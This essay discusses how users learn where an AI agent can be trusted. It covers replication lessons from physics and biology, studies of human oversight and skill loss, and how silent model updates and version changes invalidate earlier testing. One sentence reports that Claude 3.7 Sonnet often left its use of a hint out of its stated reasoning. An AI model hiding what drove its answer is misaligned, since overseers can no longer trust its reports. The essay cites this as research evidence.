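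Designers of gravitational-wave detectors wanted mirrors with a high Q. For about twenty years, Vladimir Braginsky's team at Moscow State University had reported Q values of up to 400 million for sapphire. Groups at Caltech, Stanford, Perth and Glasgow tried to match these values, but until the summer of 1999 nobody outside Moscow had measured more than about 50 million. Some Western scientists began to doubt the Russian figures.

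The measurement is difficult because the thread that holds the crystal also absorbs energy, and the losses add up:

1/Q(measured) = 1/Q(crystal) + 1/Q(set-up).

If a crystal has a Q of 400 million and the set-up absorbs 19 times as much energy as the crystal does, the reading will be 20 million. A physicist who got 20 million several times in a row could easily mistake it for the crystal's own value.

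In 1998 members of the Glasgow group spent a week in Moscow, and a Moscow physicist whom Collins calls Chekhov then spent a week in Glasgow. Neither visit produced a high reading. Chekhov left behind a piece of sapphire, and the Glasgow group spent three weeks trying twenty ways of suspending it, without getting a Q above about 20 million. When they wrote to him, he checked his notebooks and replied that this piece was not as good as he had said, but they still believed him. He returned in the summer of 1999, and after another week's work they measured a Q of more than 100 million. They got a similar result with American-grown sapphire, which suggests that the Russians' success had not depended on special crystals.

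Much of what the group learned from Chekhov was easy to describe once they had seen it. He used a very short thread, which was less likely to vibrate in step with the crystal and drain the crystal's energy. He also did his trial runs in a poorer vacuum, which halved the pumping time, and saved the best vacuum for the final measurement. Other things, such as how much to grease the thread, were harder to put into words. The Moscow team had already written in a book that a film of fat between thread and crystal was important, and had even suggested pork fat, but no one could describe the right amount. One of the Glasgow physicists could judge it by looking at the band of grease the thread left behind. Chekhov sometimes greased the thread by running it across the bridge of his nose, and the group found by trial and error that only some people's skin worked.

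The leader of the Glasgow group said that "the thing that we learned most of all was patience". The group had been inclined to accept a value after getting it several times in one morning. Chekhov would keep making tiny adjustments for days before he believed a result.

An economist should be careful about copying this habit. Almost every mistake in the sapphire experiment makes Q too low, so a physicist who keeps adjusting until the reading rises is probably removing faults. A mistake in a regression can push the estimate either way, so an economist who keeps adjusting an agent's instructions until the estimate reaches the expected value may be adding faults. The lesson that a repeated answer may come from the set-up applies to both.

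The Glasgow group trusted Chekhov before anyone had shown them a high reading, but they had more to go on than his personality. He would predict that a small change would improve or worsen the reading, and it did. These successes gave them a reason to trust his larger prediction of a high reading despite a series of failures. Collins remarks that people would almost take a similar series as disproof of a paranormal effect. An Australian group also briefly reported matching the Russian results independently in July 1999, so others could reach the high values without Chekhov in the room.

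Collins suggests that scientists report how hard a result was to get. A paper might state that the first success took 17 months and about 165 runs, and that a new sample now takes about seven runs. A reader who expected to succeed in a morning would then know not to give up after a week. Users of agents could do the same. A report that the agent "worked in 14 of 20 attempts, after two weeks of changing the instructions" would help the economist far more than a screenshot of one good answer.

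### A year spent on a shaken tube

Two laboratories can also disagree because of a difference neither has noticed. In *Sorting Out the FACS* (2014), William Hines and colleagues describe a joint breast cancer project started by a laboratory in California and one in Massachusetts. Both laboratories separated breast tissue into single cells, then used a machine to sort them by their surface proteins. Each laboratory got consistent results, but the two sets of cells looked completely different.

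In *Reproducibility Crisis in the Sciences*, Alcain (2019) recounts how laboratories in California and Massachusetts looked for the cause of a difference between their results. They used the same brands of instruments, recalibrated them in the same way and exchanged reagents, but the difference remained. After a year, they prepared cells in California and analysed them in Massachusetts. The cells looked much more like the usual Californian ones, so the difference had to come from the preparation. Two people, one from each laboratory, then sat side by side and each processed half of the same sample. The Californian shook the tubes gently, while the colleague from Massachusetts shook them hard. The researchers suspect that hard shaking knocks a fragile protein off the cells' surface.

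Each laboratory could have kept repeating its own result indefinitely. A simple lack of skill can't explain the difference, since both laboratories were experienced and neither was doing anything it recognised as a mistake.

A commenter on The Scholarly Kitchen's *Reproducible Research* (2014), which discusses the case, argued that an outside group would have found the difference at once by comparing protocols. Another answered that the laboratories had compared their written protocols but found the difference only when they worked side by side. Mina Bissell, who led the Californian laboratory, had already advised scientists who can't reproduce a result to visit the original laboratory or invite its members over (*The risks of the replication drive*, 2013). In *Replication backlash* (2013), Gelman replied that if a finding takes a year to reproduce, readers should learn this from the paper.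 Both pieces of advice are reasonable, but authors can't record a detail if they don't know it matters.

The economist and a colleague who get different estimates from the same agent could copy the side-by-side test. In the same room, each would give the agent the same question and data in their usual way, and they would compare every step. They might find that only one uploads the survey's documentation first, or that one always answers the agent's clarifying questions while the other tells it to use its own judgement.

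### What can go in an instruction file

Users can write down much of what they know about an agent. Many agents read an instruction file at the start of every session. In that file, the economist could write that 99 means a missing answer, that the agent must keep a record of every regression it runs, and that it must never drop records without reporting how many. The economist could also keep a personal checklist, with items such as checking that the sample size is the same in every table. Written advice is easy to share, and people can correct it when it turns out to be wrong.

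It is harder to write down how to recognise a problem that is not on the list. In *How Researchers Navigate Accountability, Transparency, and Trust When Using AI Tools* (Gautam, Choi and colleagues, 2026), 15 researchers, mostly doctoral students, thought aloud while using AI tools to find and summarise papers. One judged some plots by comparing the number of points and the size of the error bars with those in earlier projects. All 15 used social cues, such as whether they knew the authors' previous work, to judge whether a source was credible. Eight repeatedly checked names, dates and citations by hand.

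One participant described citations that were real but had nothing to do with the points they were meant to support. A newcomer following a checklist could have confirmed that the sources existed, but recognising that they were irrelevant took knowledge of the field. A professor in the study worried that students "would never know the applicability of information".

Gautam and colleagues did not measure whether these judgements were right, and some could easily mislead. A plot may resemble the researcher's earlier ones and still be wrong, and a familiar author's name is no evidence that the AI tool has summarised the paper correctly. But their method could help with teaching. An experienced user who says aloud what they are looking at, and why they scrolled back to the previous table, may reveal habits they would never have thought to put in a checklist.

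Software engineers' accounts suggest that supervising an AI tool is becoming a skill of its own. *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering* (Vella and Blincoe, 2026) reports a survey of 95 engineers that asked the same questions in October 2024 and April 2025. In April, 82 percent of respondents said they spent less time writing code. Engineers who answered both times were spending a modestly larger share of their time reviewing, testing and debugging. Vella and Blincoe use the term "supervisory engineering work" for directing the AI, judging its output and correcting its mistakes.

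One engineer said it was essential to recognise when the model "has lost the thread of the problem" and stop it, but that advice wouldn't tell a beginner what losing the thread looks like. The engineers also did not all learn the same lesson over the six months. One reported checking facts much less than before, while another was spending more time checking whether code was correct, secure and maintainable. The study recorded what engineers believed about their work, so it can't show which of them had become better at judging the tools. Many of them have since moved to more capable agents.

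### Practising on known mistakes

Someone learning to doubt an agent needs a teacher to tell them when they have missed an error, because they can't see this for themselves the way someone learning to build a laser can see whether it works.

Hussein Mozannar and colleagues tested a way to do this in *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding* (2023). Their software looked for groups of cases in which people relied on an AI system too much or too little, and described each group in words. People then practised on examples from these groups, with feedback. In one task, they decided with the AI's help whether a blurred street scene contained a traffic light. The practice improved their accuracy by about 5 percent. Giving people advice about when to trust the AI, without the practice, did not help. That fits what the laser builders found about written instructions,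 though the result comes from one visual task. In a second task, answering questions with help from a language model, the practice made little difference.

Training people to get more out of a tool can make them worse at doubting it. One task in the jagged-frontier experiment was beyond the model's abilities. About 84 percent of consultants working without AI answered it correctly, compared with 70 percent of those who had the model and 60 percent of those who had the model and a short introduction to prompting. The introduction may have made consultants more confident in the tool without showing them enough of its mistakes.

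To train a new assistant, the economist could collect 20 old reports, including ten in which someone later found an error. The assistant would decide which reports to accept and write down why before learning which ones had errors. The economist would then go through the missed errors with them and show where each first became visible. Some of the errors should be ones found by random checks, or the assistant will learn to catch only what the economist already notices.

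### Choosing whom to believe

Most users also hear about agents from people they can't watch at work, such as vendors, reviewers and strangers on forums. In *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman asked how a novice who can't judge a subject directly can choose between two experts who disagree about it. He considered five kinds of evidence: the arguments the experts give, whether other experts agree, what qualifications or assessments they have, what interests and biases might affect them, and how often they have been right before.

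Experts' arguments are hard for a novice to judge because the novice may not understand them. A novice can notice that one of two experts answers every objection while the other avoids them, but this may only show who debates better. AI agents that write fluently pose the same problem.

Goldman thought a track record was often the best evidence of expertise. Novices who lack the knowledge to judge an expert's claims when they are made can still check some of them later. For example, someone who can't calculate when an eclipse will happen can see on the day whether the astronomer was right. Suppose a forum user claims that an agent mishandles surveys with repeated interviews and drops records whose dates are in an unusual format. The economist can test the claim about dates in a few minutes. If it is right, the claim about repeated interviews deserves more attention, just as Chekhov's small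 predictions made his large claim more believable.

Interests matter most with vendors, who know a great deal about their own agents and profit when people use them. Like the laser laboratories, a vendor can mislead without saying anything false, for example by reporting a score from the set-up that suits its model best. A vendor's admission of a weakness is more persuasive, because the vendor has less reason to exaggerate one. Anthropic's researchers reported that when Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, it often left this out of its reasoning. Competitors have more reason to exaggerate a vendor's weaknesses, while people who sell courses on using agents, like vendors, benefit from excitement about them.

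Many people agreeing may add nothing if they are repeating one another. Goldman explained this using probability. Suppose one person has already said that an agent is good at a certain kind of analysis, and a second person agrees. The odds that the claim is true should be multiplied by

P(second agrees | claim true) / P(second agrees | claim false),

where both probabilities take into account that the first person has already made the claim. Someone who passes on everything they read is equally likely to agree either way, so the ratio is 1 and the odds don't change. Forty such posts are worth no more than one. Now suppose someone tests the agent on their own data, and would report success 80 percent of the time if the claim were true and 20 percent of the time if it were false. The ratio is 4, which would raise an even chance to 80 percent. A person who repeats only some claims can also provide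 evidence, if the true ones are more likely to get through.

The economist should therefore look for posts that describe the data, the set-up and the number of attempts, since these details suggest that the writer has used the agent rather than heard a rumour. Even first-hand reports may be a poor sample, because people are more likely to post about a spectacular success or an embarrassing failure than about routine work, and they can only report the errors they noticed.

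Users also judge one another. One engineer in Vella and Blincoe's study trusted colleagues who relied heavily on AI "much less to know what exactly their code is doing". If that engineer is right, a colleague with long experience of an agent may be a worse guide to its mistakes than someone who uses it less and checks more.

### Losing the ability to judge

All of these methods need someone who can recognise a wrong answer. One objection is that delegating to agents erodes this ability, because people learn to spot bad analyses partly by doing analyses themselves. Another engineer told Vella and Blincoe that AI "destroys process of learning something new" by providing a working solution without an understanding of why it works. The biologist in the Ai2 interviews who limited their use of AI had the same worry.

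The best-known evidence that experienced people can lose a skill comes from medicine. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that had introduced an AI system to help doctors find growths called adenomas during colonoscopies. In examinations done without AI, doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 percent of patients before the centres introduced the system and in 22.4 percent afterwards. The doctors were highly experienced, so inexperience can't explain the fall. But the study wasn't randomized, and the patients or the doctors' workload may have changed between the two periods.

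People may also fail to acquire a skill. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin randomly assigned 52 software developers to learn an unfamiliar programming library with or without an AI assistant. On a test afterwards, those with the assistant averaged 50 percent and the others 67 percent. The gap was largest on questions about finding and fixing errors, the skill developers would need to supervise an agent. Shen and Tamkin did the work at Anthropic, which sells coding tools and had no commercial reason to want this result. Some developers with the assistant did well, particularly those who asked it to explain things, but they chose how to use it, so they may have been keener to learn from the start.

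Other evidence shows that AI can help people learn. In *Learning Not Cheating* (2025), Benjamin Lira and colleagues had people practise writing cover letters with or without an AI tool, then write one unaided. Those who had practised with AI improved more, with less effort. People who had only looked at an example written by AI did about as well, so the benefit probably came from seeing good examples. Reading an agent's reports may teach an economist less, because a finished regression table doesn't show which mistakes the analyst avoided, whereas most of what makes a cover letter good is visible on the page.

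None of these experiments followed people for years or tested whether they became worse at catching an agent's mistakes. They do suggest that it matters whether people still do some of the thinking. The economist could stay in practice by doing the analysis themselves in each of the five random checks each month before reading the agent's version.

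## How long a learned boundary stays valid

Everything a user learns about an agent describes the agent as it was when they tested it. Laboratories have a similar problem with instruments, which wear out and get dirty, so they recalibrate them at intervals.

### When to recalibrate

*Assignment and Adjustment of Calibration Intervals for Laboratory Standards* (2019), guidance from the US measurement institute NIST, treats a single calibration as a record of one moment. To find out how quickly an instrument drifts, a laboratory can repeatedly measure the same stable object and plot the readings on a control chart with warning limits. It can then set the first calibration interval to the time it takes for a reading to fall outside those limits when staff can find no fault to fix.

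NIST suggests calibration intervals of ten years for an 18-inch steel rule, one year for a barometer, and six months for cast-iron weights until the laboratory has evidence that they are stable. Staff should check a new liquid-in-glass thermometer in ice every month for at least its first six months.

The interval also depends on how much an error would matter. NIST sets a reliability target of 99 percent for equipment that contributes more than a quarter of a measurement's uncertainty, and 95 percent for less important equipment. If instruments go out of tolerance at a constant rate and 95 percent are still within tolerance after a year, 99 percent are still within tolerance after about ten weeks, so the stricter target requires about five times as many calibrations.

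Laboratories can adjust the interval as results come in. One simple rule, the "staircase", lengthens the interval after an instrument passes and shortens it after a failure. AASHTO re:source, which advises construction-materials laboratories, points out that the staircase reacts to single results, so one lucky pass can lengthen an interval that was already too long.

These methods work because an instrument's past drift is a reasonable guide to its future drift. But an agent can behave the same way for months and then change overnight when its developer replaces the model. The better precedent for agents is the length bench, a long track for checking tape measures, which NIST wants recalibrated every two years if someone has used or moved it.

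### What can change

Users can usually see when a developer releases a new model, but other changes are harder to notice. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) lists changes to the system prompt (hidden instructions that the developer gives the model), the tools it can use, the safety filters, and the routing that decides which model answers a request. Any of these can alter an agent's behaviour while its name stays the same. In 2025, altered system prompts reached users of the Grok chatbot on X three times. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) reports that xAI, Grok's developer, blamed two on rogue employees and one on a bad update.

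An agent's track record can also become outdated because the user starts assigning different work. Suppose an agent runs analyses for an economist and is right on 98 percent of simple ones and 70 percent of hard ones. While one analysis in ten is hard, it is right about 95 percent of the time. This encourages the economist to give it harder work, until half of the analyses are hard and it is right only 84 percent of the time. The agent's competence boundary has not moved, but the 95 percent record no longer predicts how often it will be right.

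### A better system and a worse team

An update that makes a system more accurate can leave its user worse off if it adds mistakes where the old version was reliable. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, give the example of a doctor who has learned to trust a system's predictions about elderly patients. An update raises the system's accuracy from 95 to 98 percent, but the doctor doesn't know that its remaining errors are now on elderly patients.

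They measure this problem with a compatibility score:

C = (cases both versions get right) / (cases the old version got right).

If C is 1, the update introduced no new errors. Suppose the economist has learned which 40 of the agent's 200 reports to reject. The updated version gets 170 of the same 200 right, including 144 of the 160 that the old version got right, so C is 144/160, or 0.9. If the economist keeps accepting and rejecting the same reports, they will accept 16 wrong ones and reject 26 right ones. That is 42 mistakes, compared with 30 if they accepted every report.

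Bansal and colleagues tested the effect with their assembly-line game and its assistant, Marvin. Halfway through 150 rounds, they raised Marvin's accuracy from 80 to 85 percent. Some players got an update with no new kinds of error, and they did better than before. Players whose update failed on objects Marvin used to get right did worse than those whose Marvin was never updated, because they had to learn again which objects it got wrong.

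A player who knew the old pattern perfectly could earn $3.20 per 100 objects in the game. If all of the updated Marvin's mistakes fell on objects the player had learned to trust, earnings would drop to 20 cents per 100 until the player noticed the change. Learning the new pattern perfectly would raise earnings to $3.40, but the player would then need 150 objects to make up for every ten judged by the old pattern. These players saw the result of every choice, whereas the economist seldom learns whether a report was right and might never notice that the pattern had changed.

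Developers can reduce the problem by penalising new errors more heavily in training. Bansal and colleagues found that they could often make an update more compatible without losing much accuracy, although high compatibility reduced accuracy more. The developer decides whether to do this, and the economist can only measure the result.

### Tasks that a newer version fails

The best-known early study of changing chatbots compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, now long out of date, and found large differences on several tasks. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), the study also queried the same version twice and got different answers at rates of 2.8 and 7.0 percent. A small difference between two versions may therefore be ordinary variation between runs.

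More recent studies have counted the tasks that an older version of a model passed and a newer one fails. In *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments*, Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab (2026) used the same prompts to have successive models grade, from 0 to 3, how well a passage answers a search query. They then compared the grades with human ones.

Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite matched the human grade more often than version 3.1, but in 5.7 percent of cases it was wrong where 3.1 had been right. That figure is a share of all grades, as the accuracy figures show, although Yu and colleagues describe it as a share of the older model's correct grades. Version 3.1 was right only about 53 percent of the time, so the newer version got roughly one in nine of 3.1's correct grades wrong, giving a compatibility score of about 0.89. GPT-5 mini was much less compatible with GPT-4o mini, getting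 nearly half of the older model's correct grades wrong, for a score of about 0.52.

With a different prompt, which had the model answer a list of questions about each passage, GPT-5 mini matched the human grades more often than GPT-4o mini did. The first prompt may have suited the older model better. Similarly, a user who has spent months adapting their instructions to one version could get worse results from the next and blame the new model rather than the instructions.

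Some of the lost grades may also be debatable, since a grade of 2 where the human gave 3 counts as an error. Yu and colleagues repeated the Gemini runs and found that overall accuracy barely changed, but individual grades may still have changed.

*No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) reports similar losses in small open models. On one set of programming problems, older versions had solved between 43 and 125, and their successors failed 10 to 17 of those. The lost problems were not simply the hardest ones for the old model. None of the warning signs Sheng and Lu tested was best at predicting losses on every kind of task. The new model's confidence worked best on multiple-choice questions and simpler mathematics, while comparing the probabilities that the two versions gave to the same answer helped more often on harder mathematics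 and code. Most of these signs require access to a model's internal workings, which users of commercial agents don't have.

Models can also change between releases. Every hour for more than four months, Chauvin and colleagues sent the letter "x" to 189 model services and recorded the probabilities each gave to possible first words of a reply. They found 37 suspected changes that nobody had announced, or a little under one per service per year. None were on OpenAI's 19 services, and 34 affected open models hosted by other companies. The method detects changes but does not show whether the answers got worse, and at least one change was probably superficial.

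A silent change is hard to detect from a few answers. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4's code for a database function passed every test one day and failed one the next, and suggests that the infrastructure had changed. Chance could equally explain the failure, because a model can write different code each time.

### Five tests a week

Suppose the economist runs five known-answer tests a week and the agent passes them all. After eight weeks it has passed 40, and the rule of three puts the upper bound on its error rate at 3/40, or 7.5 percent. This is the best case, and even an agent with a true error rate of 2 percent would fail at least one of the 40 tests more than half the time.

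By the time a user learns where a model's competence ends, the model may have been replaced. Google released four Gemini Flash models in 106 days, or about one every five weeks, according to Fortune's *Google shipped four Gemini Flash models in 106 days* (2026). When Gemini 4 Neon came out in November, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that Google's releases were still speeding up. Other developers are also replacing models quickly. Epoch AI's October test of models on its own work included Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, and both had successors by its November test.

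An economist who moved to a new model every five weeks and started again each time would never get past 25 tests, so the bound would never fall below 12 percent. They could carry over some of the old record if they knew how compatible the update was. If the old version's error rate was at most e, the new version's is at most

e + (1 − e)(1 − C).

With e at 7.5 percent and C at 0.9, the formula gives about 17 percent. The true rate could be much lower, because the formula does not account for mistakes that the new version no longer makes.

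The bound depends on how many tests the agent has passed, so the economist doesn't need to spread the tests over eight weeks. The economist can save the 40 cases and run them all on the day a new version arrives.

### Two ways to be out of date

An economist who assumes that a new version is at least as good as the old one at everything will rely on it too much where it makes new mistakes, while one who judges it by the old version's failures will rely on it too little. In early 2025, models missed most of the errors in economics papers, by Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott's measure. Someone who gave up on using them for this task then may still be doing by hand what the best model now does well.

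Under-reliance of this kind can last longer than over-reliance, because avoiding a task produces no evidence that the agent can now do it. A colleague or a later dataset may expose a wrong report that the economist accepted, but if the economist never gives the agent survey data because an earlier version misread it, they won't find out that its successor reads it correctly. Their saved cases should therefore include some that the old version failed, as well as those it passed.

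### Three remedies and their costs

| Remedy | Main cost | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Keep using a fixed version | The user goes without later improvements | Changes to other parts of the system |
| Rerun a private set of test cases | Time to build the set and mark the answers | Changes on tasks unlike those in the set |
| Have developers publish where behaviour changed | Developers' time, and public admission of weaknesses | Changes on tasks the developer never tested |

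The simplest way to keep a learned boundary valid is to keep using the same version of the model, where the developer allows it. Abraham and Bucknall examined nine developers and found that five documented how to request a version that stays the same. A model's name is often an alias for whichever version the developer currently recommends. The name "deepseek-chat", for example, covered ten documented releases in nineteen months. Only two of the nine developers published a central list showing which version each alias stood for. Seven of the nine also ran a chatbot, and none of those seven disclosed exactly which version the chatbot was using.

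A fixed version is also available for only a limited time. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* explains that the company regularly retires older models and notifies affected customers. *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* says it does so because keeping old models available is expensive and complicated. The economist could run an open model on their own computer indefinitely, but it would be weaker. Fixing a version makes most sense for the length of a project, so that the first and last of the 200 reports come from the same agent.

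A private test set lets the economist learn how the agent performs on their own kind of work. *RADE* (2026) recommends testing each update on both a permanent set of cases and a fresh one. The permanent set allows a direct comparison between versions, and the fresh set helps reveal whether the economist has gradually tuned their instructions to the old cases. *RADE* also proposes counting how often two versions take a different kind of action, such as answering a request or declining it. This takes little work because it needs no answer key, but it misses cases where the new version still answers but is now wrong.

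When the economist compares two versions on the same 40 cases, only the cases that one version gets right and the other gets wrong show which is better. If the versions are equally good, each of these cases is as likely to favour one as the other. If there were six such cases and all favoured the old version, that would be fairly strong evidence that the new one is worse on this kind of work, because chance alone would produce that result less than 2 percent of the time. A split of four to one in favour of the old version would be weak evidence. The economist should run each case several times, or they may mistake ordinary variation between runs for an effect of the update.

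Frequent testing gets expensive. Chauvin and colleagues describe a project that ran a benchmark on five models four times a day and stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day. They estimate that hourly checks with 100 short algebra questions would cost $332 a year at GPT-4.1's prices, compared with 14 cents for their one-letter method. A full policy analysis uses far more computing than an algebra question. Where a service reveals the probabilities, the economist could use the one-letter method routinely and run the 40 cases only when it detects a change or a new version arrives. However, only 23 percent of the services that Chauvin and colleagues could reach revealed them.

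The third remedy would spare thousands of users from each having to discover the same change. Eight of the nine developers in Abraham and Bucknall's study kept a public log of releases, but the logs recorded new models and prices much more consistently than changes in how existing models behaved. Abraham and Bucknall propose that developers disclose changes to components such as system prompts, and update their documentation when answers to a large set of test prompts change by more than a set amount. They acknowledge that developers might then keep behaviour steady on those prompts while it changed on others. Users could publish their own comparisons, but six of the nine developers have terms of service that restrict benchmarking or could be read as restricting it.

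Before switching, the economist can also run both versions on their next 20 real questions and start by checking the reports that disagree. This requires 20 extra analyses, and it won't reveal mistakes that both versions make. But it tests the update on the economist's current work, including the harder questions they have only recently begun to give the agent.
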